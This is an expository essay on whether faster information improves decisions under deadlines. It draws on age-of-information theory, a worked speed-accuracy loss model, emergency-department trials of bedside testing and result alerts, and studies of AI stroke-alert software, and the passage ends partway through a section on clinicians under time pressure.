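# Does Faster Information Improve Decisions Made Under Deadlines?

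## The interval between collecting information and deciding

People who decide under a deadline rely on information collected earlier. A doctor treats a patient based on blood drawn an hour ago, and a commander approves a strike based on a photograph taken that morning. Hospitals, trading firms, armies and AI developers pay to shorten the interval between collecting information and acting on it because they expect better decisions.

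Shortening the interval between collecting information and deciding often improves decisions, because harm has less time to build up before someone acts and conditions have less time to change. But a shorter interval can also leave less time to think, and people who receive more information sooner may misread it, be overwhelmed by it, or find that a rival has already adjusted to it. Whether a decision improves depends on which part of the interval shrinks and how people use the time saved.

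### Stages of the interval

The interval consists of collection, transmission, waiting to be noticed, interpretation, deliberation and action. For example, doctors use the D-dimer blood test to help rule out a clot in the lung. A nurse draws the blood, a laboratory tests it, and the result goes into the patient's electronic record, where it stays unread until the doctor, who is busy with someone else, opens the record. The doctor then interprets the result for this patient, weighs a CT scan against sending the patient home, and orders the scan. Latency is the time from the observation until it reaches the person who decides, which here is from the blood draw until the doctor reads the result. Deliberation time runs from then until the doctor commits to a choice, and it includes interpretation.

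Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) drew up a similar list for engineers who must decide what to automate: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. The list leaves out the waits between these functions, which can be long. Koziatek, Swartz and colleagues (2019), in *Decreasing the Lag Between Result Availability and Decision-Making in the Emergency Department*, examined a year of visits to three New York emergency departments. Without an alert, a median of 80 minutes passed between the arrival of a chest X-ray result and the order to admit or discharge the patient. When staff had signed up for a phone alert, the median was 56 minutes. Between an abnormal D-dimer result and the CT order that follows it, the median was 14 minutes without an alert and 6 minutes with one. These times include both waiting and thinking, because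 the researchers had no record of when a doctor first read a result. Staff also chose when to subscribe. They did so in only 2.7% of visits, and may have done so when they needed just one more result before the patient could leave. The alerts may therefore explain only part of the difference. Hospitals have also run randomised trials.

A laboratory that cuts five minutes from its own work saves the patient five minutes at most, and perhaps nothing if the doctor checks the record only between patients. The slowest stage limits the speed of the whole process. Laboratories may be unable to see this from their own figures. The review *Errors within the total laboratory testing process* defines total turnaround time as the time from ordering a test to deciding on treatment, but notes that laboratories often report only the time spent in the laboratory because they lack timestamps for the other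 stages.

### Latency and age of information

Latency is the time information takes to arrive, and age is how old the underlying observation is when somebody uses it. If a satellite photographs a bridge at noon and the picture reaches an analyst at 12:05, the latency is five minutes. If the analyst relies on that picture at 6 p.m. because the satellite has not passed over again, the information is six hours old. Similarly, a lender can retrieve a credit file in a second, but the file may describe last month's finances.

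*Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) surveys work by network engineers on measuring how old a receiver's information is. If the newest update a receiver holds dates from time u(t), its age at time t is Δ(t) = t − u(t). Age rises by one minute every minute until a newer update arrives, then drops to the time that update spent in transit. One counterintuitive result in this field is that sending updates less often can make the receiver's information fresher, up to the point where updates become too rare. This is because a source that sends updates as fast as it can may clog the channel, so that the receiver gets old, backlogged messages.

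Regularity matters too. Subedi and Shrestha (2026), in *Information Latency*, whose "information latency" is what engineers call age, give the average age for updates separated by random gaps T:

average age = E[T]/2 + Var(T)/(2·E[T])

Here E[T] is the average gap between updates and Var(T) is its variance. If updates arrive exactly every 30 days, the information is on average 15 days old. If they arrive at random (a Poisson process) but still 30 days apart on average, the average age doubles to 30 days, because a decision at an arbitrary moment is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one.

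How much the age of information matters depends on how the observed quantity changes over time. Subedi and Shrestha show that for a quantity that wanders without limit, uncertainty about its present value grows in proportion to the information's age. For a quantity that tends to return to a normal level, uncertainty rises quickly at first and then flattens, so cutting a day from the delay reduces uncertainty more when the data are fresh than when they are already old.

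Information also gets older while the decider deliberates. An observation made at minute 0 is ten minutes old when the decision is made at minute 10, whether it arrived at minute 2 or minute 6. If the deadline is fixed, a faster channel lets the decider either think longer about the same observation or wait for a newer one and think about that instead.

### Three changes that all count as "faster"

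A decision might take ten minutes from observation to choice, with six minutes spent delivering the information and four spent deliberating. New equipment could cut delivery to two minutes.

If the deadline is fixed at minute 10, the decider now has eight minutes to think, and all the saved time goes to deliberation. An auction that closes at a set hour has a fixed deadline.

The decision-maker may instead still think for four minutes and choose at minute 6. The thinking is as good as before and the action comes four minutes sooner, which is what hospitals hope for when they speed up a test.

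Under compression, the time for deliberation shrinks along with the time for delivery. A manager or a rival sees that information now arrives in two minutes instead of six, and expects an answer at minute 4 instead of minute 10. The decider then has two minutes to think instead of four. In a log that records only the total time, this would appear to be the most successful of the three changes.

### Measuring decision quality

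To tell these changes apart, researchers need to measure how good the decisions were. Koziatek and colleagues, for instance, measured how soon doctors discharged or admitted patients, which doesn't show whether the doctors made the right choice. Some problems have a known right answer. For others, researchers can compare the choice with that of an expert or a computer, for example by using a chess engine to grade a player's moves, or wait for outcomes such as deaths, profits or return visits to hospital.

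The people affected by a decision care most about its outcome, but outcomes depend partly on luck. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave students descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles, along with their outcomes. The students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker, yet they still tended to rate decisions more highly when they had ended well. A preregistered replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, found the same effect. Averaging over many cases removes much of the luck, but a single famous success or disaster is weak evidence that the decision behind it was quick enough or too quick.

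Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can attribute a poor choice to bias only if the experiment gave participants the information a rational agent would need to identify the best choice. Of 39 studies that reported bias in AI-assisted decisions, 10 met that standard in at least one condition.

Who sets the pace also matters. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) found that faster moves in professional chess tended to be better moves. But the players chose how long to think and took longer over harder positions, so we cannot infer from this result how well they would have played if an organiser had halved their time.

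### A model of the trade-off

A small calculation shows how the same gain in delivery can help or hurt. The numbers are invented for illustration. Let

expected loss = (chance of error × cost of error) + (delay cost per minute × total minutes)

and let the chance of error after d minutes of deliberation be 0.5·exp(−d/4). With no time to think, the decider is tossing a coin between two options, and each further 2.8 minutes halves the chance of error. An error costs 100. The table gives the loss for three different costs of delay.

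| Case | Delivery + deliberation (min) | Chance of error | Loss, delay cost 0.5 | Loss, delay cost 2 | Loss, delay cost 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6 + 4 | 18.4% | 23.4 | 38.4 | 68.4 |
| Fixed deadline | 2 + 8 | 6.8% | 11.8 | 26.8 | 56.8 |
| Earlier decision, same deliberation | 2 + 4 | 18.4% | 21.4 | 30.4 | 48.4 |
| Compression | 2 + 2 | 30.3% | 32.3 | 38.3 | 50.3 |

At a delay cost of 2 a minute, keeping the deadline cuts the loss from 38.4 to 26.8, and deciding four minutes earlier cuts it to 30.4. Compression leaves the loss almost unchanged at 38.3 because the extra errors cancel the gain from faster delivery, even though the decision comes in less than half the time. Compression produces a larger loss than the slow baseline when the delay cost is 0.5 a minute (32.3 against 23.4), but a smaller one when it is 5 (50.3 against 68.4). At that higher delay cost, keeping the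 deadline is the least effective of the three changes because the decider keeps deliberating while losses from the delay accumulate.

The best deliberation time in this model is 4·ln(12.5/c) minutes, where c is the penalty per minute of delay. That gives about 12.9 minutes for a penalty of 0.5, 7.3 for a penalty of 2 and 3.7 for a penalty of 5. The formula does not depend on when the information arrives, so someone who already deliberates for the best length of time has no reason to deliberate less when it arrives sooner.

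The sum has an old form, which statisticians call Bayes risk. *When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs* describes it as a linear combination of expected delay and expected loss from the decision. *Degenerate boundaries for multiple-alternative decisions* writes it as the penalty for an error times the error rate, plus the penalty per unit of time times the average decision time. The curve for errors follows a pattern familiar from the psychology of hurried choice. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, explains that accuracy rises from chance level in the fastest responses to a ceiling in the slowest.

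The harm from delay does not always grow at a steady rate. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) distinguishes urgency, where every further minute does harm, from a deadline, where delay does little or no harm until a cut-off and a great deal after it. Before such a cut-off, answering early has little or no benefit, so the decider should use the available time.

The 1991 paper *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 2013) describes a medical program called Protos that makes this kind of trade-off. Rutledge, who supplied the emergency-medicine expertise, estimated the harm to a patient from each second of delay in micromorts, or one-in-a-million chances of death. After each step of its calculation, the program compared the expected benefit of a more precise probability with the harm from further delay, and it stopped when the harm was at least as great. For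 a patient with a possible life-threatening breathing disorder, it stopped after 20 seconds. When the harm from delay was set lower in the same case, it ran for 40 seconds.

### Why an ideal reasoner is never worse off

In the model, compression does damage by reducing thinking time, not because early information is harmful in itself. For a single ideal reasoner, it has been proved that free information cannot lower the expected value of a decision. The proof is usually named after the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1967, though Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to a 1931 article by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

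Someone who looks at the information before deciding can pick the best action for each possible finding, while someone who decides without looking must pick a single action to cover them all. The person who looks can still pick that same action every time if nothing better turns up. Subedi and Shrestha apply the same reasoning to timing. A person with the newer information can always make the choice that the older information would have led to.

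The word "free" is important here. As Ahmed and Salow point out in *Don't Look Now*, it excludes costs in money, time and lost opportunity. The freedom to ignore what one learns also matters. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers a cautious agent who holds a range of probabilities and judges each option by its lowest expected value. If that agent must act on a signal, even a free one can leave it worse off.

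People making real decisions violate the proof's assumptions in at least three ways, one of which is that their attention is limited. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013) describes software for the screens that flight engineers at NASA's Mission Control used to monitor the Space Shuttle's engines. Showing one more reading took almost no computing, but an engineer needed time to review it, and confusion over a crowded screen during an engine burn could delay a decision that might save the Shuttle. The software, in service from 1993, expanded the data on a troubled subsystem and kept the rest compact.

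People also weigh noisy signals wrongly. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) shows that raw sensory data can worsen a decision when the decider does not work out what the data imply about what happens next. Ahmed and Salow give a stranger case, in which someone glances at an unmarked clock whose hand can point in any of 60 directions and can tell its position only to within one place either way. If the hand points to 53, the person can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so "even" looks like the better bet, but it loses. Wherever the hand points, the losing bet looks better in the same way. A person who knew exactly what the glance had revealed could correct for this, but Ahmed and Salow argue that people may not know. Other philosophers dispute their account of the evidence.

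Finally, the proof doesn't cover decisions made against an opponent. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) uses two rival manufacturers as its example. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production is free. If both firms choose at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm, the follower, instead sees the other's output before choosing its own, the leader, knowing this, makes 6 units. The follower's best reply is 3 units, and its profit falls to 9. Promising to ignore the leader's output doesn't help the follower, because the leader knows that once it has made 6 units, the follower would earn less by making any number other than 3.

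## Faster test results in emergency departments

Emergency departments come close to the case in which earlier information should never hurt, because no rival reacts to a blood test and its result is the same whether the doctor reads it early or late. They are also one of the few settings where researchers have randomly assigned some patients, weeks or doctors to faster delivery of results and compared them with the rest. Results usually arrived much sooner, but most patients left the department only slightly sooner, if at all.

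### Where the minutes go

Most of the trials concern point-of-care testing, in which a nurse analyses a few drops of blood on a small device in the department instead of sending a tube to the central laboratory. Chaisirin, Wongkrajang and colleagues (2020), in *Role of Point-of-Care Testing in Reducing Time to Treatment Decision-Making*, timed each step. They studied 248 patients at Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok who needed a test of blood salts such as sodium and potassium, and randomly assigned each patient to a bedside device or the central laboratory. The cases were urgent or semi-urgent, but not immediately life-threatening.

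| Step | Bedside device (median min) | Central laboratory (median min) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival to first assessment by a doctor | 25 | 25 |
| Assessment to blood draw | 36.5 | 32.5 |
| Turnaround of the salt test | 5 | 87.5 |
| Blood draw to last result of any kind | 72 | 87.5 |
| Result to treatment decision | 10 | 15 |
| Decision to departure | 117.5 | 185.5 |
| **Arrival to decision** | 106.5 | 204.5 |
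| **Arrival to departure** | 240 | 395.5 |

In both groups, about an hour passed before anyone drew blood. The central laboratory then took longer than any other step before the decision, and moving the sample there took 21 minutes. The longest wait came after the doctor had decided, when patients spent another two to three hours in the department.

The gains in this trial seem too large to have come from faster testing alone. The device returned the salt test 82.5 minutes sooner, yet patients left 155.5 minutes sooner. Part of the difference arose after the decision, when a quicker blood test has no obvious way to help. The groups also differed by chance: 24% of the bedside patients had no other medical conditions, compared with 13% of the laboratory patients. Chaisirin and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the bedside patients easier to decide about and send home. Staff also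 knew which patients had the faster test and may have sped up their care.

Of the 124 patients in the bedside-testing group, 98 also needed tests from the central laboratory. The last result typically came back 72 minutes after the blood draw. Doctors typically decided on treatment 70 minutes after first seeing the patient, and the draw came about half an hour into that time, so many of them probably decided before the remaining results came in. The trial did not measure whether those decisions were right. The bedside device could not analyse 23 of the 147 cartridges, mostly because nurses were still learning to fill them, and it gave one falsely high potassium reading.

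Nurses in Bangkok brought results to the doctors, which may be why decisions followed within 10 to 15 minutes. In the New York departments that Koziatek and colleagues studied, doctors without an alert had to find results in the electronic record. There, the median time from the result of a basic metabolic panel, which includes the same salts, to the order to admit or discharge the patient was 128 minutes. That order can come long after the first treatment decision, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, patients in a department like New York's would typically wait more than two hours even if the laboratory were instantaneous.

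### Larger trials of bedside testing

*Impact of Point-of-care Testing on Length of Stay of Patients* reports the largest trial, which randomised whole weeks in a French emergency department. In some weeks the department ran its blood tests on bedside analysers, and in others it sent them to the central laboratory. The trial included 23,231 patients and analysed the length of stay of 20,923.

Results arrived an average of 51 minutes sooner in the weeks with bedside testing, taking 28 minutes instead of 79. Patients stayed an average of 203 minutes in those weeks and 210 minutes in the others. The estimated reduction in stay was 9 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 22 minutes shorter to 5 minutes longer, so the difference could be due to chance.

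Only 36% of the patients had blood taken, and the rest could benefit only indirectly, for example from a less crowded department. Among those who did, the estimated reduction was 17 minutes, with an interval from a 34-minute reduction to a slight increase. By this estimate, these patients saved about a third of the 51 minutes, and even the most favourable end of the interval is well short of the full amount.

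Jang, Shin and colleagues (2013), in *Use of a comprehensive metabolic panel point-of-care test*, found that bedside testing shortened stays. They randomised 10,244 patients who needed a metabolic panel at a single academic hospital. The median stay was 350 minutes with the bedside test and 372 minutes with the central laboratory, a difference of 22 minutes (confidence interval 4 to 40 minutes). Among patients who went home, the difference was 12 minutes.

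This trial and the French one found similar reductions in length of stay for patients who had blood taken, 22 and 17 minutes, although this trial is usually counted as a success for bedside testing and the French one as a failure. The simplest reading is that bedside testing takes perhaps 20 minutes off a stay of several hours. In the trial by Jang and colleagues, the reduction was 6% of the median stay.

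A Norwegian trial published in 2025 compared bedside and laboratory testing for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. Doctors use troponin tests to rule out a heart attack in patients with chest pain, and the result often determines their decision. According to Joshua Belfer's summary in the medical digest JournalFeed, the trial's 1,494 patients were in the department for 174 minutes with bedside testing and 180 minutes with laboratory testing. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 17 minutes shorter to 4 minutes longer with bedside testing.

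One reason may be that the hospital measured troponin twice, an hour apart, and a faster analyser doesn't shorten that hour. Doctors need both measurements because a changing level helps distinguish a heart attack from other causes. The bedside test also lacked a validated rule for interpreting the two measurements, and doctors still ordered a laboratory troponin test for nearly 28% of patients in the bedside-test group.

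The researchers found no difference in heart attacks, deaths or procedures to reopen the heart's arteries within 30 days. This comparison is one of the few direct checks on whether faster results made care less safe. But only about 5% of the patients, roughly 75 people, had the type of heart attack that the test is mainly meant to detect, so the trial could have missed a modest increase in harm.

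### Getting doctors to notice results

A hospital can also tell doctors when a result is ready, without changing anything in the laboratory, so that they don't have to keep refreshing the record, as *Smartphone Alerts for Lab Results Speed ED Discharge* points out.

In *Push-Alert Notification of Troponin Results to Physician Smartphones*, Verma, Wang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 13 of 26 emergency doctors at a Toronto hospital to receive troponin results on their phones. The 26 doctors treated and discharged 1,105 patients with chest pain. According to Relias Media's *Push alerts can reduce time in ED for chest pain patients*, the median time from the final troponin result to the decision to discharge was about 26 minutes shorter with alerts (68.5 minutes, compared with 94.3 without).

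The total stay fell by less, from 345 to 328 minutes, and JournalFeed's *Push Alert Labs* notes that this difference was not statistically significant. It adds that the researchers could not tell whether doctors had read the alerts. Because the trial randomised doctors, a few unusually quick ones in either group of thirteen could have affected the result. Even so, the central estimates suggest that phone alerts shortened the stay by about as much as the bedside analysers did, without any change to the laboratory. More than an hour still passed between the result and the decision, so doctors had other reasons to wait.

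Koziatek and colleagues found that clinicians made decisions sooner after a result when they received an alert, but the difference varied widely by test. The median time from result to decision was 55 minutes with an alert and 105 without for urinalysis, 37 and 80 for a panel of respiratory infections, and 116 and 128 for the metabolic panel. They suggest that alerts may help most with tests that take a long time to come back. But the study was not randomised, and the 15 clinicians who accounted for nearly 80% of the alerts may already have been faster than their colleagues.

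Of the ways to get existing results noticed sooner, a dashboard has the largest reported gains. In *How data velocity changes decisions*, Espinosa, Kim and Prada (2026) studied a hospital emergency department that introduced a real-time dashboard showing when test results were ready. They analysed 64,152 decisions by 387 physicians. With the dashboard, stays were about 75 minutes (13%) shorter and charges were 25% lower. Doctors also admitted fewer patients to hospital, and patients were more satisfied.

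A 13% reduction of 75 minutes implies that stays had lasted more than nine hours, so there was a lot of waiting to remove. The gains were largest under high workloads, when doctors are most likely to leave a finished result unread. They were also larger in less common cases, where Espinosa and colleagues argue that early signals are especially valuable.

The dashboard study observed the introduction of a new system without randomising who used it. A hospital that installs a dashboard may also be retraining staff or pressing them to move patients along, and the mix of patients can change. A display that shows which patients are ready may also help nurses and managers coordinate, in which case some of the benefit has little to do with how the doctor uses the information. The fall in hospital admissions is encouraging only if the patients who went home were well enough to do so. A trial that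 switched the display on in randomly chosen weeks, as the French researchers did with their analysers, would address most of these doubts.

### Records from other hospitals

Some of the information a doctor needs already exists in another hospital's files. In *Bridging Organizational Divides in Health Care*, an emergency doctor describes the older method of getting the patient to sign a consent form, faxing it to the other hospital and hoping for a reply. This often failed in the evening or at night because most records departments were closed. A technology manager recalls clinicians waiting about three hours for a patient's discharge summary to be faxed, which they could then find at once in a shared electronic system.

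Everson and colleagues used time stamps in one academic hospital's electronic record to study what happened when records from outside the hospital arrived sooner. They followed 2,163 emergency patients whose doctors had looked at such records. According to the review *The Effects of Health Information Technology on Quality of Care*, electronic exchange delivered the records about 58 minutes faster. Each hour saved was associated with a stay about 53 minutes shorter, slightly less imaging and a 2.4% lower likelihood of admission.

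That is close to a minute off the stay for every minute saved, compared with about a minute for every three in the French trial. Perhaps doctors were waiting only for the records. But a busy night could also produce this pattern, because it slows both record retrieval and everything else in the department. The researchers had no control group, and they found no direct association between how the records arrived and patient outcomes. Outcomes were associated instead with the speed of access, which depends on many things besides the technology.

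### Whether quick tests lead to more testing

A common objection to faster testing is that doctors will order more tests. If a blood test takes five minutes, a doctor may order it for someone who would otherwise have gone home untested. An abnormal result that doesn't indicate illness may then lead to a scan, so the patient stays longer.

Most of the bedside trials can't show whether a fast analyser changes how often doctors test, because they enrolled patients only after a doctor had decided to order the test. Jang and colleagues, for example, randomised patients who were already due to have a metabolic panel. Randomising by week is better suited to the question because the fast analyser is available before the doctor decides whether to take blood. But it makes the French estimate for patients who had blood taken harder to interpret. If doctors tested more people with minor complaints during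 the bedside weeks, the average stay in that group would fall even if nobody left sooner.

The trials show that doctors sometimes duplicate tests. In Norway, they repeated more than a quarter of the bedside troponin tests in the laboratory, apparently as a precaution. When staff don't fully trust the faster test, the hospital pays for both tests and the patient still waits for the slower result.

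Making existing results visible sooner seems to have the opposite effect. Espinosa and colleagues found that doctors ordered fewer and more targeted tests once they had the dashboard. This makes sense if doctors choose tests in sequence. A doctor who expects a D-dimer result to go unnoticed for an hour may order the CT scan at the same time to avoid a second wait. Seeing the result promptly lets the doctor skip the scan if the D-dimer is normal and the patient's risk is low. The records study also found less imaging when outside information arrived sooner, though neither study was randomised. The objection therefore applies more strongly to tests that are quick and easy to order than to quicker access to results that doctors have already ordered.

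### Speed at the bottleneck

The usual explanation for the disappointing trials is that they sped up a stage that was not the bottleneck. Suppose a doctor needs three results before deciding: a troponin that takes 60 minutes, a metabolic panel that takes 80 and a CT report that takes 120. Cutting the panel to 10 minutes does not shorten the wait, because the doctor still needs the CT report. If the CT report is cut to 70 minutes instead, the wait falls by 40 minutes rather than 50, because the panel still takes 80.

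After the decision, the patient may still have to wait for a bed, a specialist or transport. Chaisirin and colleagues mention two earlier trials in which bedside testing didn't shorten stays, and whose researchers blamed a shortage of staff and ward beds. A doctor's limited attention can also cause delays. The phone alerts and the dashboard both addressed this problem, which may be why they did relatively well. An AI agent's work can be delayed in the same way when a person must review it before it goes ahead.

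This explanation accounts for most of the results, but it is easy to apply after the fact, because we can conclude that the test was the bottleneck if stays got shorter and that something else was if they didn't. It also doesn't explain why the dashboard led to fewer tests, since that depends on how doctors use what they learn. A fairer way to check the explanation would be to compare places where the slowest stage is known to differ, and recent studies of stroke care allow such comparisons.

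### AI alerts for stroke

Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery in the brain. Brain tissue starts dying at once and continues to die until blood flow returns. If the clot is in a large artery, doctors can often remove it in a procedure called thrombectomy. Only specialised hospitals do this, and many patients arrive first at a smaller hospital. Several companies sell AI software that checks CT scans for blocked arteries within minutes, and some of it alerts the stroke team by phone.

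*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of such alerts at four hospitals in the Houston area. The academic hospital switched the software on last, and the researchers randomised the order of the other three. They compared patients treated before and after the switch.

Two European studies from 2026 also compare periods before and after hospitals introduced AI, but without randomisation. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* (Karlsson, Cadeborn and colleagues, 2026) covered a Swedish region with one specialised hospital and six smaller ones. *CATalyze-AI* (Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026) followed patients transferred from two small Catalan hospitals to a specialised hospital in Barcelona. *Artificial intelligence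 imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England* (Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues, 2025) compared patients at 26 hospitals whose scans doctors reviewed with AI to patients whose scans they reviewed without it.

| Study | Patients | Time saved | Patients' function afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues (randomised) | 243 | Arrival to thrombectomy 11 minutes shorter | No significant difference at 90 days |
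| Karlsson and colleagues | 970 | Scan to thrombectomy 35 minutes, against 47 before | No significant difference at 24 hours or 90 days |
| Olive-Gadea and colleagues | 265 | Arrival to thrombectomy 31 minutes shorter | No difference at 90 days |
| Nagaratnam and colleagues | 28,670 (transfer times for 747) | 128 minutes at the first hospital before transfer, against 192 without AI | Little or no disability at discharge in 47.1%, against 45.6% without AI |

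#### Patient outcomes

The Houston trial found no significant difference, but the 11 minutes saved may still matter. After 90 days, 42% of patients treated while the software was in use could live independently, compared with 32% of those treated before. The odds ratio, adjusted for age and stroke severity, was 1.3, with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 4.0, so the true effect could be a large benefit or a serious harm. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues think a trial of this size was unlikely to detect the effect of an 11-minute gain in such a varied group of patients.

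The death rate fell from 31% to 13%, far more than one would expect from saving 11 minutes. The researchers had no clear explanation. Fewer patients in the later group had a blocked internal carotid artery or serious bleeding after treatment. These differences may have contributed, though they could be due to chance. The trial included only patients who had a thrombectomy, so it can't show whether the software helped doctors find more people who needed one, or how much time they lost to false alarms.

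Finding more patients may be the larger benefit. NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) reports that the share of stroke patients receiving thrombectomy doubled at the hospitals in the English study, from 2.3% to 4.6%. But Nagaratnam and colleagues report that it also rose at England's other hospitals, from 1.6% to 2.6%. Much of the increase would therefore probably have happened anyway. However, 69% of those other hospitals were also using AI by the end of February 2023, so the comparison may understate its effect.

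The comparison between individual patients has a different weakness, because doctors may have influenced which scans the software analysed. They used it for only 54% of patients, and at some hospitals they may have had to send it the scan by hand. A doctor who already suspected a treatable clot would have had more reason to do so, and would also have arranged a transfer faster. Patients whose scans went through the software had more severe strokes but had been less disabled beforehand. After the researchers adjusted for these differences, use of the software was still associated with more thrombectomies. In both groups, 10.5% of patients died in hospital. Some of the researchers worked for Brainomix, which makes the software, although the analysis was done independently of the company.

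#### Where the time came from

The Swedish and Catalan studies are more useful for testing the bottleneck explanation because they timed separate stages. In Sweden, nearly all the improvement came from patients who first went to a smaller hospital. Their median time from scan to thrombectomy fell from 120 to 99 minutes. The software produces maps of blood flow in the brain, and at the smaller hospitals the maps reached the neurologist only 3 minutes sooner. The other 18 minutes of improvement must have come from later stages. Karlsson and colleagues suggest that the specialists on call could see the scans on their phones wherever the patient was, which reduced uncertainty and the need for further calls.

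They also considered whether the waiting ambulance explained the faster treatment. In this region, the crew waits 20 minutes at the first hospital in case the patient needs to go on to another, so a slightly faster decision might avoid a long wait for a second ambulance. But the share of patients who continued in the same ambulance fell in the second year with the software, while treatment remained faster, so this can't be the main reason.

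At the specialised hospital the overall reduction was not significant, but during working hours the time from scan to thrombectomy fell from 29 minutes to 25 by the second year. At night and on weekends the treatment team is on call from home and may need up to half an hour to get ready, so a faster reading of the scan is less useful. This difference fits the bottleneck explanation, although the researchers treat their subgroup results as exploratory.

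In Catalonia the software did not speed up the decision to transfer a patient, although it was meant to. The median time from arrival to the request for an ambulance was 59 minutes before the software was introduced and 61 after, and the adjusted difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Stroke neurologists were already assessing these patients by video and could see their scans. The protocol encouraged them to transfer patients based on a basic CT scan that the software had flagged, without waiting for a more detailed scan of the arteries. Olive-Gadea and colleagues think the neurologists preferred findings they could check for themselves.

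Patients still reached treatment 31 minutes sooner. Over the same period, the share of cases in which the small hospitals did the detailed scan themselves rose from 28% to 81%, and the share of patients whose imaging the specialised hospital had to repeat fell from 79% to 42%. The researchers attribute the faster treatment mainly to the extra scanning at small hospitals, which probably came more from wider availability of scanning than from AI. Here an extra test early on removed a later delay, so more testing isn't always a drawback of speed.

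Hospitals that were already fast seem to gain little. *AI Tools Show Limited Impact on Stroke Outcomes at Already-Optimized Centers* (Mann, 2026) describes a comparison of 876 stroke patients treated before and after a busy American stroke centre introduced several AI tools. Outcomes did not improve significantly. Maria Sanmartin, who led the study, expects the greatest benefit at hospitals with less efficient procedures or fewer specialists. In *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, Zahran, Fuqha and colleagues (2026) cite a tool that flagged bleeding in the brain but did not help radiologists report scans sooner. They conclude that AI can shorten parts of stroke care, but that evidence of benefit to patients remains limited.

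A large enough trial can show such a benefit. In *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality*, Zhang, Ding and Jing (2026) randomised 77 Chinese hospitals with 21,603 stroke patients. Patients at hospitals that used the decision support system had fewer new strokes and other vascular events over the next three months. However, the system helped doctors choose treatments, so its success is not evidence for faster alerts. No trial of stroke alerts has been nearly as large.

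## What less time to think does to accuracy

Faster test results rarely reduce the time doctors have to think. When the time to decide is also compressed, people have to think faster, and the same person usually makes more errors on the same problem. Heitz describes this speed–accuracy trade-off in insects, rodents and primates.

### How evidence builds up to a decision

*Regulation of the decision threshold by the locus coeruleus* reports an experiment in which most rats were more accurate when they waited longer before choosing. The 32 rats watched lights flash on their left and right, then poked their noses into one side for a reward. About three-quarters of the flashes came from the rewarded side, so a single flash could mislead a rat, and watching more of them improved its chances. The rats could answer whenever they liked, typically took about a second, and were right 76% of the time.

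Psychologists describe this kind of choice between two options with the drift-diffusion model. The decider keeps a running total of the evidence, starting from zero. Evidence for the correct option pushes the total up, and evidence for the wrong one pushes it down. The total wanders because the evidence is noisy, but on average it rises at a rate v, the drift. If it reaches an upper bound at +a, the decider stops and chooses correctly. If it reaches a lower bound at −a first, the decider stops and makes an error. With σ for the amount of noise, the formulas in *Collective Decision-Making in Ideal Networks* (2014) come to:

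P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/σ²))

mean time = (a/v) · tanh(av/σ²)

Suppose v and σ are both 1. With the bounds at a distance of 1, a decision takes 0.76 units of time on average and is right 88% of the time. Halving the distance to 0.5 cuts the average time by 70%, to 0.23 units, but accuracy falls to 73%, so errors more than double, from 12% to 27%. Doubling the distance to 2 raises accuracy to 98%, but the average decision then takes 1.93 units. An average of 0.23 units is therefore enough to raise accuracy from 50% to 73%, while raising it from 88% to 98% takes another 1.17 units.

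A decision can be slow in this model for two reasons. The decider may be cautious and set the bounds far apart, which improves accuracy. Or the problem may be hard, so that each piece of evidence reveals little and drift is low, which makes errors more likely even though the decision takes longer. *Autistic and non-autistic children's perceptual decision-making in visual orientation and motion tasks* reports that children set their bounds further apart when instructed to favour accuracy over speed, but their drift did not change. If a deadline brings the bounds closer together and also leaves drift unchanged, hurried people settle for less evidence but interpret it as well as before.

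Accuracy also depends on who chooses when to stop. A decider with bounds at 1 stops sooner when the evidence is clear early and later when it isn't, taking 0.76 units on average and choosing correctly 88% of the time. If every decision instead gets exactly 0.76 units, after which the decider must pick whichever option is ahead, accuracy is 81%. A manager who sets the same time limit for every case may therefore lose accuracy without saving any time overall.

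The model assumes that evidence keeps coming in for as long as the person deciding waits. This is true of flashing lights, but a doctor who has read a page of symptoms won't find new ones by looking at it longer. Extra time helps only if the doctor uses it to think of other diseases, check their reasoning or look something up.

### Clinicians under time pressure

In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* (2020), Van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues put 16 clinical questions to 85 final-year medical students, 16 physicians and 8 nurses in Australia. One question was whether a patient who had a heart attack two days ago could start nicotine replacement therapy. Participants got 31% right from their own knowledge, about what guessing would achieve. They then answered the same questions using a search engine for medical papers, with 3, 6 or 9 minutes to search for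 each answer.

Participants answered 65% of the questions correctly when they felt they had more than enough time and 41% when they felt they had too little. They were also more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one when they felt short of time.

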